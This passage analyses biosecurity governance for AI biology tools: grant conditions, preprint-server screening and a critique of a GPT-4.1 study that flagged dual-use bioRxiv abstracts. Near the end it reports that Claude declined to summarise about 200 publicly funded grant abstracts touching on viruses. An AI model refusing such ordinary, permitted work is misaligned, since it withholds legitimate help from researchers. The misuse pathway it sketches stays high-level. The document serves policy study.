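A short self-assessment is the least demanding condition. It makes applicants think about misuse while they can still change the project, and it gives the funder something to hold them to. To save time, a funder could follow NTI's advice and review only shortlisted proposals. But applicants are assessing their own projects, and numerical scores can make guesses look precise. In CEPI's summary table, a project scores 1 if it involves no laboratory work and 5 if it does, so a dangerous model built entirely on a computer gets the lowest risk score on one of the five rows. The form has no rule for combining the rows into an overall rating. Two or three plain questions with written answers would probably be more useful to a reviewer.

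Evaluating models before release would do more to reduce risk, but it is much harder to arrange. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that voluntary testing will be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, most developers know little about biosecurity and no standard tests exist. They would give the job to a federal agency and limit it to two classes of model: those trained on very large amounts of biological data with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and those trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that few people can get. The computing threshold is far beyond what an ordinary university grant can buy, so a funder that borrowed the idea could ignore it and concentrate on the data.

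Bloomfield and colleagues want evaluators to set thresholds in advance, use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks and start from a presumption of openness. In 2024 they expected existing models to pass. Tests of a model as released may still miss capabilities that others can add later. The developers of Evo, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. Within weeks of its release, other scientists had retrained it on a harmless family of viruses that infect humans. Evaluators should therefore test how easily someone could add a missing capability.

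Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, object that making developers responsible for testing can burden innovation. They propose that governments first fund shared benchmarks and central assessments, then require developers to use them. The same order is right for grants, because a funder that demands an evaluation nobody knows how to perform will receive only the applicant's own assurances.

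A research group can write a release plan for weights and data without waiting for better tests. Before training, the group states what it will publish, who will have access to the rest, and what would change those decisions. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) offers tiers that match access to risk, so applicants needn't invent their own. But restricted access takes staff and money, often long after a grant has ended. It can also be unfair. CEPI, which is building a restricted-access system for vaccine design, says a key challenge is ensuring that responsible users everywhere can get what they need. It brought the problem to a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026.

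Buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders is the easiest condition to check, since an auditor can look at the invoices. Federal grants in the United States will soon require it, so adding the condition would make the most difference elsewhere. UKRI's *Biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* directs researchers to the UK's screening guidance, and NTI reports that participants in the first forum for the compact's funders discussed putting screening into grant agreements. The condition has no effect on a project that orders no DNA. Teran, writing for NTI, reports that a bipartisan US bill, S.3741, would make screening mandatory for suppliers, though it might miss the new AI-designed sequences that also worry NIST. Even so, the law would cover orders from buyers without grants, whom funders cannot reach.

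The last condition is a budget line for safety work. Rivera objected that academic groups couldn't afford to check users, and a funder can solve that directly. Wellcome already pays for biosafety training, and for staff to manage biological risks at institutions that have no such staff. Its list doesn't mention model testing or secure hosting, so an AI group would have to ask for that funding. The NTI compact suggests setting aside a fraction of grant funds, but a fixed fraction would be wasteful. At 2%, a group with a £500,000 grant for a model that counts pollen grains would have to spend £10,000 on safety work it may not need. It makes more sense to pay for safeguards only where the self-assessment has found a need.

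### When the funder requires openness

Some funders require their researchers to publish early and openly, which can conflict with a release plan. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research in the United States, has had such a rule since 1 January 2026. Its scientists must post articles that represent major contributions from their laboratories as "initial and revised preprints", as quoted in the Open Access Tracking Project's *Immediate Access to Research*, under a licence that lets anyone copy and reuse them. HHMI's *Immediate Access To Research* names bioRxiv as the preferred server. The Gates Foundation has required preprints since January 2025. SPARC, an open access advocacy group, presents both funders as examples of how to change the incentives in scientific publishing.

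Under the HHMI rule, a group that finds something alarming can still decide not to publish. Normally, if it chose to publish, a journal's reviewers might ask it to cut a sensitive method before the paper became public. But if the initial version must go online as a preprint, that request comes too late, and the licence lets others keep sharing the original. The group would have to make any cuts before posting, without outside advice.

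HHMI also expects its laboratory heads to share enough data, software and materials for other scientists to reproduce and extend their results. A group that kept its model on a private server and answered requests for predictions might let others reproduce its results, but they would find it hard to extend a model they could only query.

The sentence that creates HHMI's preprint requirement contains no exception for misuse risk, and it is unclear whether HHMI or the Gates Foundation would waive its rules for a paper that raised such a risk. A researcher with such a project should get an answer in writing before accepting the money. Funders could make this unnecessary by stating whether misuse concerns take priority over their sharing rules. UKRI does this reasonably well. Its researchers must consider national and biological security before they share anything, and beyond that they must follow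 its open research policies. Very few papers would need an exception, so allowing one would do little harm to open science.

### A model clause

A funder could combine the most useful of these conditions in one clause:

> 1. The applicant will state whether the project will train an AI model on sensitive data about pathogens or toxins, or could reasonably produce a model that helps someone make them more harmful. Answering yes will not lower the proposal's score.
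> 2. If the answer is yes, then before training starts the applicant and the funder will agree on a release plan, the tests the model must undergo, who will run them, and which results would restrict release. The funder will pay for the tests and any safeguards.
> 3. The grant holder and its partners will not release the weights, sensitive data or related code until the funder has seen the test results. The funder will reply within 30 days.
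> 4. The grant holder will buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.
> 5. The grant holder will promptly report any serious new misuse risk.
> 6. If this clause conflicts with the funder's rules on open publication or data sharing, this clause overrides them, but only for the material it restricts. Either side may ask to review a restriction. Paragraphs 3 and 6 continue after the grant ends.

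In an ordinary project, a group might request £400,000 to adapt an open protein model to find barley proteins that survive hot summers. It plans to publish the weights and test 50 proteins in the laboratory. The applicant answers no to the clause's question, and a reviewer who knows the field can see that this is correct. The group must choose a DNA supplier that screens orders, which it may already use. It does not have to run any tests for the funder and can publish whenever it likes, so complying with the clause takes perhaps ten minutes.

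Suppose another group wants £1.5 million to predict which strains of a poultry virus are likely to start infecting people, so that farms can vaccinate early. It will train its model on unpublished measurements from a partner laboratory. The applicant answers yes. Before the award, she and the funder agree on an outside evaluator, a set of tests that use harmless stand-ins, and a score above which the model's weights will stay private. The funder adds £60,000 for testing and two years of secure hosting.

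The finished model scores above the limit. The group keeps the weights and the measurements private, and veterinary agencies send in strains and get predictions back. The group posts a preprint on how well the model works, without the details that the agreement restricts. Under paragraph 6, the group hasn't broken the funder's sharing rules.

Several things could still go wrong. The agreed score is a judgement, and no one has shown that models that score below it are safe. The farms will lose the service when the hosting money runs out unless someone pays to continue it. If a company later releases an equally capable model, the restriction will achieve very little, and the group should ask the funder to lift it. If the applicant had answered no, only an alert reviewer would have stopped her from publishing everything.

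## Screening preprints before they are posted

For a purely computational project, screening by a preprint server may be the first outside check. By then the research is finished, so the server can affect only what becomes public and when, and its only real chance to do so is before posting. medRxiv, the server for health research, removes posted papers only in extremely rare cases, for legal or safety reasons, and even a withdrawn paper stays available with a watermark.

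*Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) cites an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting. The servers bioRxiv, medRxiv and arXiv check every submission.

### How bioRxiv screens a paper

bioRxiv (2022) describes two steps in its screening process. First, in-house staff check that the submission is complete and is the right kind of article. bioRxiv takes research papers with new data, not commentaries, narrative reviews or stand-alone protocols. A paper about a software tool must include data, such as results from using the tool. Staff also look for photographs that identify patients, and software searches for plagiarism.

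Next, a volunteer scientist who leads a research group, whom bioRxiv calls an Affiliate, considers whether the paper is biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. If the Affiliate has doubts, the content team discusses the paper and can consult bioRxiv's founders, other Affiliates or outside advisers. The team may return the paper to the authors with concerns to address, or decline it because it would be better published after peer review. In 2022 about 5% of submissions did not meet bioRxiv's criteria, and screening usually took 24 to 48 hours.

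The non-profit openRxiv now runs both bioRxiv and medRxiv. Screening still seems to take about 48 hours, according to bioRxiv & medRxiv (2025). openRxiv does not appear to have published a newer overall refusal rate. The nearest figure, which measures poor quality rather than danger, comes from its head, Richard Sever. He told *Nature* that the two servers together turn away more than ten manuscripts a day that seem formulaic and may be AI-generated, according to infoDOCKET's *AI content is tainting preprints* (2025).

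Screening for public harm has mostly targeted bad claims. bioRxiv gives the example of a paper that disputes the link between tobacco and cancer. In *The Story behind the Science*, Sever (2026) recalls that during the pandemic the people running the servers worried about runs on over-the-counter medicines and refused all purely computational predictions of COVID treatments. One eminent biologist called them "wimps" for doing so.

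Peer review can catch a false claim about a drug, but a dual-use paper is most dangerous when it is correct. If reviewers confirm that a dangerous method works, the paper becomes more useful to an attacker. A preprint server that declines such a paper as "better after peer review" therefore only passes the decision to a journal editor, who may not have a procedure for it.

bioRxiv's account of its screening does not mention dual-use research. Smith and Sandbrink did find a statement elsewhere that the server checks for "material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk", but little public detail about what that means.

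### Other servers and journals

medRxiv uses the same two steps with more safeguards. According to medRxiv (2022), clinicians and other health professionals do the second reading, staff check for ethics approval and trial registration, and the process typically takes two to four days. Its public guidance lists dual-use research of concern among the material that could endanger the public. It also explains that medRxiv accepts papers only in English because it can't screen for dangerous content in other languages.

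medRxiv has changed its practice when circumstances changed. Smith and Sandbrink report that it used to decline work on pathogens with pandemic potential, but began accepting studies of the COVID virus because other scientists urgently needed to know about new variants.

arXiv covers physics, mathematics, computer science and some quantitative biology, so a paper on a new protein model could easily go there. Volunteer moderators judge whether a submission meets scholarly standards and is of interest to its field. arXiv's published reasons for declining a paper include plagiarism, lack of originality and offensive images, but not potential for misuse. The list is not exhaustive, and arXiv can decline anything. A moderator who notices a dangerous design can therefore act on it, but has no published instruction to look for one.

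The publisher Springer has a fuller written policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*. Springer's editors can take expert advice or send a manuscript for a peer review of its dual-use risk specifically. They decline the paper if the risk outweighs the benefit, which Springer expects to happen "only very rarely". Where regulations exist, authors should disclose whether their study falls under them and name the authority that approved it.

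*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, a 2021 paper, reports that only a minority of life science journals had written dual-use policies. It adds that in the best-known disputes, including those over bird flu and horsepox, the editors and advisers ultimately favoured publication. A server that adopted the best journals' policies would gain a clear procedure but would probably still refuse very few papers.

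### What outsiders and screeners can't see

bioRxiv doesn't publish detailed criteria for public harm or say how many papers it has changed or refused because of possible misuse. The 5% might include dozens of dangerous papers a year or none at all. Microbiologists have raised this problem before: *Preprinting Microbiology* called in 2017 for servers to have transparent policies on dual-use research.

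*Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a 2022 forum post, proposed helping preprint servers reject dangerous papers. Its author said they had about three hours' experience in biosecurity and asked for criticism. One commenter replied that specific public criteria could give attackers a list of the topics experts consider dangerous. That is a good reason to keep the detailed criteria private, but a server could still report each year how many papers it referred to experts, altered and refused, without naming their topics.

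Screeners also see little beyond the manuscript. They don't routinely learn what a university panel decided or what conditions a funder set. For an AI biology tool, most of the risk may lie in the weights, the training data or the sequences the model produced, which authors often put in a code repository or a supplementary file. medRxiv posts supplementary files "as is", although its screeners must be able to open them. An author can change a linked repository after the paper is posted. Even a screener who had the weights could hardly test a model in 48 hours.

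### The moderators' workload

arXiv is struggling to keep up with the checks it already makes. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools. The server received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latter led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers.

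Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that good papers can wait days or weeks because a relatively small group of authors sends in many low-quality ones. arXiv had already stopped accepting some review and position papers in computer science and begun requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author.

The cap has not yet reduced the total number of submissions. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though one month is too short to judge the cap's effect. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all of its authors, so members of a large collaboration can avoid the limit by taking turns submitting.

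Avasthi (2026), an advocate of open science, objects that even rejected papers count towards the limit. She also argues that volunteers' available time now determines how much science enters the record each month. Her complaint would also apply to misuse screening if a server added it without adding staff.

The cap isn't a biosecurity measure, since one dangerous paper a month is enough to do harm. But any new check would compete for the same moderator hours. One extra minute on each October submission would take arXiv's moderators about 700 hours, the equivalent of more than four full-time jobs. arXiv could avoid most of that work by checking only papers related to biology. bioRxiv has a much lighter load. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 52,000 of its preprints from 2024 and 2025, or roughly 500 a week. An extra minute on each would take about eight hours a week.

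### Seven options for a server

A server that wants to do more has at least seven options, listed from least to most intrusive. The appeal routes are suggestions. bioRxiv's account mentions correspondence with authors but no formal appeal, and arXiv's appeal decisions are final and come without feedback.

| Option | Who decides | How an author could appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Author declaration | The author, with staff checking for an answer | Correct the answer at any time |
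| Question about institutional review | The author, with staff checking any approval | Send a letter from the institution |
| Automated flag | Software picks papers, and a person decides what to do | None needed, because a flag alone has no effect |
| Expert referral | The content team, on expert advice | Answer the concerns in writing or ask for a second expert |
| Delay | The content team, within a fixed limit | Ask a senior colleague who was not involved |
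| Posting without some methods or files | The content team, after discussion with the author | Ask a different expert to review each cut |
| Refusal | Two senior people, after expert advice | Appeal to a small panel outside the server's staff |

Smith and Sandbrink recommend that repositories for data, code and protocols ask authors to declare that their material has no dual-use potential under a list of criteria. The repository would reject material with dual-use potential unless the authors had reduced the risk. The declaration takes a minute and might alert an author who had never thought about misuse, but it fails when authors don't recognise the risk or choose to hide it. Authors would learn to hide the risk if declaring it led to automatic rejection, so a server would do better to send any submission with declared dual-use potential to a human reader.

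A preprint server could also punish false declarations, but proving them would be difficult. arXiv suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, and its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that this takes "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm the penalty and the author can appeal. Dual-use potential is usually a matter of opinion, so a wrong answer about it usually leaves no such evidence. A server should probably penalize only authors whose answers contradict a document, such as a review they failed to mention.

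Asking about institutional review is more useful because authors can answer with a fact. The server could ask whether a university panel or funder has assessed the work for potential misuse and whether it set any conditions on publication. If a group and its funder had agreed to keep a poultry virus model private, the group could say so in two sentences, and the screener could then check that the preprint didn't link to the model's weights. In the United States, the cover letter rule in the July 2026 policy might require some authors to answer, if preprint servers count as publication outlets.

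Most computational groups will truthfully answer that nobody has reviewed their work. If a server held that against them, it would penalise independent researchers and scientists in countries with no review system. Smith and Sandbrink cite an index in which only 1% of countries had appropriate oversight of dual-use research on especially dangerous pathogens. Servers should look more closely at an unreviewed paper only when something else about it is worrying.

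Software could check every paper and flag a few for a person to read. According to Manusights' *Journals using AI submission screening*, a vendor's comparison of publishers, Springer Nature already runs automated checks that cover misuse threats, and a human expert double-checks the results. Software can miss a dangerous paper, or flag so many harmless ones that volunteer reviewers will probably start to skim. Authors may also learn which words trigger a flag and avoid them. A commenter on the forum proposal worried that screening would encourage people to disguise dangerous work.

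Before medRxiv existed, bioRxiv opened two categories for clinical research and had a medical doctor look at every paper in them, as Sever describes. It could similarly send papers about AI tools that design parts of viruses to an expert. If one paper in 200 needed an expert, that would be two or three a week. Finding the experts would be harder, because few people understand both virology and machine learning. Those who do may be working on the same problem as the authors, whose unpublished results they would see. A server would need rules on conflicts of interest, and sometimes two experts from different fields.

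A delay gives a university time to finish its review or someone time to prepare a defence. If nobody has such a task, waiting achieves nothing, and the authors may lose credit for a discovery. During an outbreak, a delay could lead to deaths. Sever credits the early preprint of a British trial of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, with saving lives during the COVID pandemic. A server should therefore limit the delay, perhaps to two weeks, and tell the authors what will happen during that time.

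The server could also post the paper without a sensitive method, dataset or set of weights. medRxiv already does something similar to protect patient privacy, by having authors remove identifying details and invite readers to contact them for access. For dual-use material, Smith and Sandbrink suggest repositories that control access but keep a public record, so that authors still get credit and peer reviewers can check the full work. This is safer than having authors decide which strangers should get access. But a skilled reader may be able to work out what is missing, and other scientists can't fully check a result without it.

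US policy offers little help with partial publication. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 presidential directive treats basic research as either fully open or classified. A privately run preprint server can still ask an author to omit part of a paper, but someone then has to store that part and decide who may read it.

Refusing to post a preprint makes sense when its central result is the hazard and cutting parts of the paper wouldn't help. Refusal is also the option most likely to backfire. The forum proposal's author imagined someone so angry about a refusal that they post the dangerous article on Twitter, where it goes viral. A private explanation and a real chance to appeal would make that less likely. The explanation should be clear enough for the preprint's author to answer, and the server shouldn't announce the refusal, because others would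 then know which paper to look for.

### Posting somewhere else

Screening will do little to stop a determined author. If bioRxiv turns a paper away, its author can try a server that doesn't screen, put the paper on a personal website or upload the code to a repository. A group that cares more about the model than the paper may never submit anything to a server.

Screening can do more with careless authors. A scientist who has spent three years on a vaccine may never have considered how someone could misuse one supplementary table. If a screener points out the risk before the paper is posted, she may well remove the table and be grateful for the warning. Nobody seems to have measured how many authors would react this way, but bioRxiv could find out from its own records, since it already returns some papers with concerns.

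Pushing papers to other outlets also creates security risks. A commenter on the forum proposal warned that an outlet which collects refused papers could have a higher concentration of dangerous material than anywhere else. A paper on an obscure website has fewer casual readers, but an attacker who is searching for it needs only one copy. An author who has moved to another outlet may not come back, so the server loses the chance to advise on their next paper.

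Funders that require preprints can unintentionally make it more likely that a paper refused by one server is posted on another. If bioRxiv refuses a paper because it could be misused, an author bound by a rule like HHMI's might post it on a server with less careful screening to comply. These funders should accept such a refusal as a valid reason not to post a preprint.

A preprint server has no control over code repositories, so they need separate attention. The server can only ask authors to submit a fixed version of any linked model or dataset and to say whether they plan to release more later. If the content team is worried about a model's weights, it could ask the authors to keep them private while an expert reviews them. Authors can't undo the release of weights, so the server should ask about them on the submission form rather than wait for a screener to follow the link.

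### A shared standard among servers

If the large servers used the same questions and definitions, an author couldn't avoid scrutiny by switching from one to another. They already have something to build on. The forum proposal quotes Sever as saying that dual-use screening "already happens to an extent" and that arXiv is in regular contact with bioRxiv and medRxiv. medRxiv also refuses manuscripts already on another server, so it has a practical reason to know what the others post.

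The servers could also share a pool of experts, which would help most with papers that combine biology and machine learning. A server that refuses a paper because it could be misused could tell the others in confidence. Any server that later receives the paper should still review it independently, because if refusals were automatic, one mistaken decision could shut an author out of every major server.

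Agreeing on the standard would be difficult. Another commenter on the forum proposal, who worked on managing biological risk, pointed out in 2022 that there were no best practices for servers to adopt, and advised treating any new screening as an experiment. A common standard would also have to apply by subject, because a question that makes sense for every paper at bioRxiv would waste the time of most physicists at arXiv.

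An agreement among servers would not bind personal websites, code repositories or servers that did not join, and it would not give volunteer screeners more time to read each paper. The large servers could still fairly easily agree on a short form and a joint list of experts, and count how often they used each.

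## What a study of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints showed about automated screening

Automated flags would save volunteer screeners time only if software can pick out the few preprints that need an expert. In May 2026 Sharma and three colleagues published what they call the first systematic analysis of dual-use content on open preprint servers. They use it to argue that institutions, funders and servers must change their rules. The study shows that a small team can screen two years of bioRxiv abstracts, but it gives little evidence that the screening finds the right papers.

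### How the study worked

The researchers collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025. They kept the 2,361 papers (4.5%) that passed a keyword filter, which searched mostly for the names of pandemic pathogens, US select agents and chemical agents. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then scored the newest 1,000 of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria.

Nine of the criteria are types of DURC, such as making a pathogen harder to treat. Three concern PEPPs: whether the work involves a pathogen with pandemic potential, whether anyone deliberately enhanced it, and whether the study examined its spread through the air between mammals. The last five, which the researchers call governance criteria, cover technical detail that might help someone misuse a dangerous agent. The researchers defined these five themselves and acknowledge that nobody has validated them externally.

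The model could count direct evidence, where the abstract states a worrying method or result, or contextual evidence, where the experiment's design only implies one. A score of 3 meant clear contextual evidence or partial direct evidence. In all, 232 papers (23.2%) scored at least 3 on at least one criterion.

A language model's answers to the same question can vary, so the researchers scored papers more than once and averaged the results. They also tried a second OpenAI model, GPT-OSS, whose weights anyone can download, and scored two control sets.

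### What the 23% means

The 23.2% is a share of papers that had already passed the keyword filter. If the other 1,361 papers that passed were similar, about 550 of the 52,713 preprints would reach the threshold, or 1%, which is roughly five a week. They may not be similar, since the newest papers partly reflect recent outbreaks.

The 52,713 preprints may not be a complete collection either. The researchers collected the same 12 pieces of information on each paper that bioRxiv supplies for preprints later published in journals. If they used that source, they left out every preprint that had not reached a journal, including those that only the server had checked.

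Sharma and colleagues write in their abstract that dual-use content often exceeds "established risk thresholds", but they chose the threshold of 3 themselves. Small error rates also add up quickly, because a paper reaches the threshold if it scores 3 or more on any of 17 criteria. Suppose the model wrongly gave a 3 or more to 1.5% of harmless papers on each criterion. If those errors were independent, about 23% of harmless papers would reach the threshold. Real errors probably overlap, which would lower that figure.

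The first PEPP criterion is especially easy to meet because it covers any research on a pathogen that could spread widely among people, and the keyword filter had already selected papers that name such pathogens. A paper on vaccinating people against such a pathogen could score 5. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) note in *Discerning dangerous gain of function* that the 2024 US policy counted only pathogens that researchers had enhanced, created or recreated. In the preprint study, high scores were most common on the PEPP criteria, so some of the 232 papers may simply be about a well-known disease.

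None of the 17 criteria covers whether someone could easily misapply the work to do serious harm. That judgement is central to the 2024 definition of DURC, as set out in the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*.

### How consistent the scores were

Sharma and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that researchers normally use to check whether several people classify material in the same way. It compares the disagreement in the scores with the disagreement that chance would produce:

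alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers treat 0.80 or more as reliable and 0.67 or more as good enough for exploratory work.

The correction for chance matters when nearly every answer is the same. Suppose a model checks 100 abstracts twice for a rare problem and flags two each time, but flags only one abstract in both runs. The runs agree on 98 of the 100 abstracts, yet alpha is about 0.49, because two runs that almost always answer no would agree on most abstracts by chance.

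| Criteria | GPT-4.1: range of alpha | GPT-4.1: number at 0.67 or above | GPT-OSS: range of alpha | GPT-OSS: number at 0.67 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DURC (9) | 0.53 to 0.80 | 4 | 0.25 to 0.83 | 3 |
| PEPP (3) | 0.55 to 0.78 | 2 | 0.50 to 0.84 | 2 |
| Governance (5) | 0.33 to 0.73 | 1 | 0.31 to 0.65 | 0 |

Sharma and colleagues report slightly different totals. They say that eight GPT-4.1 criteria reached an alpha of 0.67 and none reached 0.80. The eighth has an alpha of 0.668, which reaches 0.67 only if rounded up. With the same rounding, the highest alpha, 0.797, would reach 0.80 and count as reliable. They also say that ten GPT-OSS criteria reached 0.67, but according to their own figures, only five did.

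A more serious problem is that six of the nine DURC criteria have clearly different names in the reliability results and in the definitions.

| Label | Name in the reliability results | Name in the definitions | GPT-4.1 alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | Enhanced transmissibility | Altered host range | 0.752 |
| D5 | Enhanced virulence | Aerosol transmission | 0.613 |
| D6 | Immune evasion | Altered tissue tropism | 0.758 |
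| D7 | Novel platform | Environmental persistence | 0.721 |
| D8 | Scaled production | Weaponisation | 0.531 |
| D9 | Weaponisation | Novel properties | 0.668 |

A reader can't tell which criterion some of these alphas belong to. For example, the alpha for how consistently the model recognises weaponisation could be either 0.531 or 0.668.

Some of the low alphas may have causes other than the model. The researchers point out that unclear definitions can lower alpha, and so can a few changed answers when very few papers score above zero.

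A model can also be consistent but wrong. GPT-OSS was slightly more consistent than GPT-4.1 at recognising pandemic pathogens, but its average score on the screened papers was far lower, at 0.19 against 1.16. They can't both be well calibrated, and we can't tell from the study which is closer to the truth. A server that switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-OSS might flag far fewer papers even if scientists' submissions hadn't changed.

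GPT-4.1's average score of 1.16 is puzzling because the researchers' chart shows that most papers scored zero on most criteria. Even if every score above zero were a 5, about 23% of all scores would have to be above zero to produce that average. The figure may be an average of something else, such as each paper's highest score.

### No answer key

Checking whether the flags are right requires papers whose status is known, but Sharma and colleagues had no expert labels and no papers known to be of concern. Their control sets can help show whether the screened papers score higher than others, but not how many worrying papers the method misses. The researchers also don't say which model scored the control sets, which matters because one model's average is six times the other's.

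Another comparison is with uniform random scoring, in which every score from 0 to 5 is equally likely. A random scorer would average 2.5 and give almost every paper at least one score of 3 or more. This is a very weak test, because even a useless program that gave every paper zero would look nothing like a random scorer.

Researchers who screen for fake papers have better training data. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) also used only titles and abstracts, but they trained their software on 2,202 retracted papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. No similar public list of dual-use papers seems to exist, and publishing one could be an information hazard. In *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, Rubinstein, Grant and colleagues found that the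 model could reliably rule out irrelevant papers for a review of opioid policy, but they advised others to test a language model on their own task before relying on it.

Expert labels would help, but experts also disagree about some papers, and software can hardly be expected to give a clear answer on those. Godbold and colleagues asked three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, whether 22 virus papers described dangerous gain-of-function research. The specialists agreed on 15 and split on seven. They might have disagreed more if they had worked independently, but the second and third were responding to the first one's written assessment. The results also include one paper twice, once as unanimous and once as split.

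Nobody appears to have published a replication of the preprint study or a reply to it. Repeating it should be fairly easy, since Sharma and colleagues say they are releasing their prompts, scoring rules and annotated dataset. GPT-4.1 is well behind today's best models, so a run with a newer model might produce more consistent scores.

### Papers that name no dangerous agent

The most important weakness is the keyword filter, because a paper that contains none of its terms never reaches the language model. Sharma and colleagues argue that the old forms of oversight are no longer adequate for AI, but their filter may miss the papers that best support this argument. For example, a paper on a powerful new protein design model might not mention any pathogen, and a paper on AI-designed bacteriophages might not name any agent on the lists.

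The study also can't show that AI has increased the amount of dual-use content on bioRxiv. None of its criteria records whether researchers used AI, and its sample includes no earlier years for comparison.

The filter also lets in papers that have little to do with dual use. Some of its terms cover whole groups of viruses, including harmless ones, and at least one listed toxin is a standard reagent in brain research.

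Godbold and colleagues showed that "gain of function" is a poor search term for finding dangerous research. They collected 20,099 abstracts containing the phrase from PubMed, a large index of biomedical papers. They used word lists to exclude 14,750, mostly about human genes and diseases, and people reviewed the rest. Only 145 seemed to concern dangerous gain-of-function research, and 59 of those were reviews, commentary or policy papers. Of the 86 experimental papers, 47 were about antimicrobial resistance, and the reviewers judged that only 15 of the other 39 involved dangerous work.

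A search for the term "gain-of-function" would also miss most of the relevant research. Godbold and colleagues found 62 papers in which scientists had moved genetic sequences linked to disease from one microbe to another, and they considered most of this work dangerous gain-of-function research. Only 12 of the papers used the term in their title or abstract.

A different kind of search could find more AI papers. For *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI searched for biological terms such as "protein design" paired with terms such as "machine learning" and found about 34,000 candidate papers. A language model classified each paper as relevant, irrelevant or possibly relevant, based on its title and abstract. Epoch AI kept the possibly relevant papers because missing a relevant one was worse than checking an extra one, then used the model to screen the full texts. This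 process identified 1,196 AI models. Epoch AI wanted to catalogue tools rather than find dangerous papers, but a similar search would at least bring a new design tool to a screener's attention.

### Other attempts at automatic classification

Caswell, Ting and colleagues did have expert labels for an older project, *Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications* (2019). They trained several simple programs on 272 abstracts that an expert had sorted by dual-use potential. The best programs caught about 90% of the abstracts with dual-use potential and wrongly flagged fewer than 30% of the others. That false alarm rate would still be too high for a preprint server, because even a 20% rate would flag thousands of harmless bioRxiv papers a year.

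Caswell and colleagues also found that their experts' keywords were not the strongest signs of dual use. The programs did well only when they also used the surrounding words. Most of the keywords were general terms rather than names of pathogens, so this was not a direct test of a filter like the one in the preprint study. But it suggests that software should analyze the whole abstract before ruling a paper out. A language model could now do that for every new preprint, without a keyword filter.

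The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, has funded similar software that looks for relationships between the organisms, hosts and experiments in a paper, according to a contract record on G2Xchange. The project covered the 15 agents and toxins in the older US policy, and the developers set up the software separately for each of seven experimental outcomes. Preprint server staff who are considering building their own tool could ask the agency how well this one worked.

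In 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used machine learning and expert review to find about 7,000 papers on gain-of-function and loss-of-function research. It wanted to map the whole field, including work that weakens pathogens, so its count is a poor guide to how many papers are dangerous.

*Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) describes an accidental case of automated flagging. While building a detector for AI-written text, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude to summarise 49,683 abstracts of Japanese research grants. Claude declined about 200, or 0.4%, because they concerned viruses or other subjects with dual-use potential. All of the projects had already won public funding. A chatbot's safety filter has a different purpose from a screening tool, and a preprint server that used a general language model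 would need to decide what to do with papers the model refuses to read.

### From a published abstract to misuse

Sharma and colleagues describe a route from publication to harm in three steps:

1. Preprints contain technical detail about sensitive research.
2. Language models summarise, translate or adapt that detail for people with little expertise.
3. With the help of commercial DNA synthesis, cloud laboratories or automated equipment, some of those people may be able to attempt dangerous experiments.

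The researchers say they examined only the first step. Other studies give mixed evidence on the remaining two. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that AI greatly improved novices' accuracy, but the Boston laboratory trial found no clear effect on its main outcome.

The study only partly supports even the first step. The researchers read only titles and abstracts, but technical detail mostly appears in methods sections, supplementary files and code. The governance criteria come closest to measuring how much detail a paper reveals, but they were also the least consistent group. Four of the five fell below 0.67 with GPT-4.1, and all five did with GPT-OSS. The study is better evidence that many abstracts discuss sensitive subjects, which is unsurprising on a server with many microbiology papers.

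Sharma and colleagues defend their focus on the first step by arguing that it is the only point where safeguards can work at scale before publication. That may be true, but safeguards can also prevent harm after publication, for example when a DNA supplier refuses an order at the third step.

The researchers are open about most of these limits. They say that their scores are not "definitive risk judgments", and they don't claim that the flagged papers are dangerous or their authors negligent. They also warn that others could use such tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research. They are less cautious in their conclusion, where they write that the question is now "whether we can afford to delay" these safeguards, although they have not tested whether any of them would work.

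### The four proposals

Sharma and colleagues make four proposals, none of which would need a new law:

- Preprint servers could let authors declare dual-use content by ticking boxes.
- Journals could keep abstracts open but show detailed methods only to verified researchers, as some genetic databases do with sensitive data.
- Applications for grants for high-consequence research could include a short self-assessment.
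- Institutional biosafety committees could use simple screening software to decide which submissions experts should read first.

The study comes closest to testing the last one. But the researchers scored preprints, which describe finished work, while a committee reads plans. They also didn't measure how much time the software would save or how many worrying projects it would rank near the bottom. A committee could limit the damage from wrong scores by using the scores only to set the order of review and still reading every plan.

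The proposal for journals has the weakest connection to the results. It would restrict access to methods sections, which the researchers didn't read, while leaving open the titles and abstracts where they found the content that worried them.

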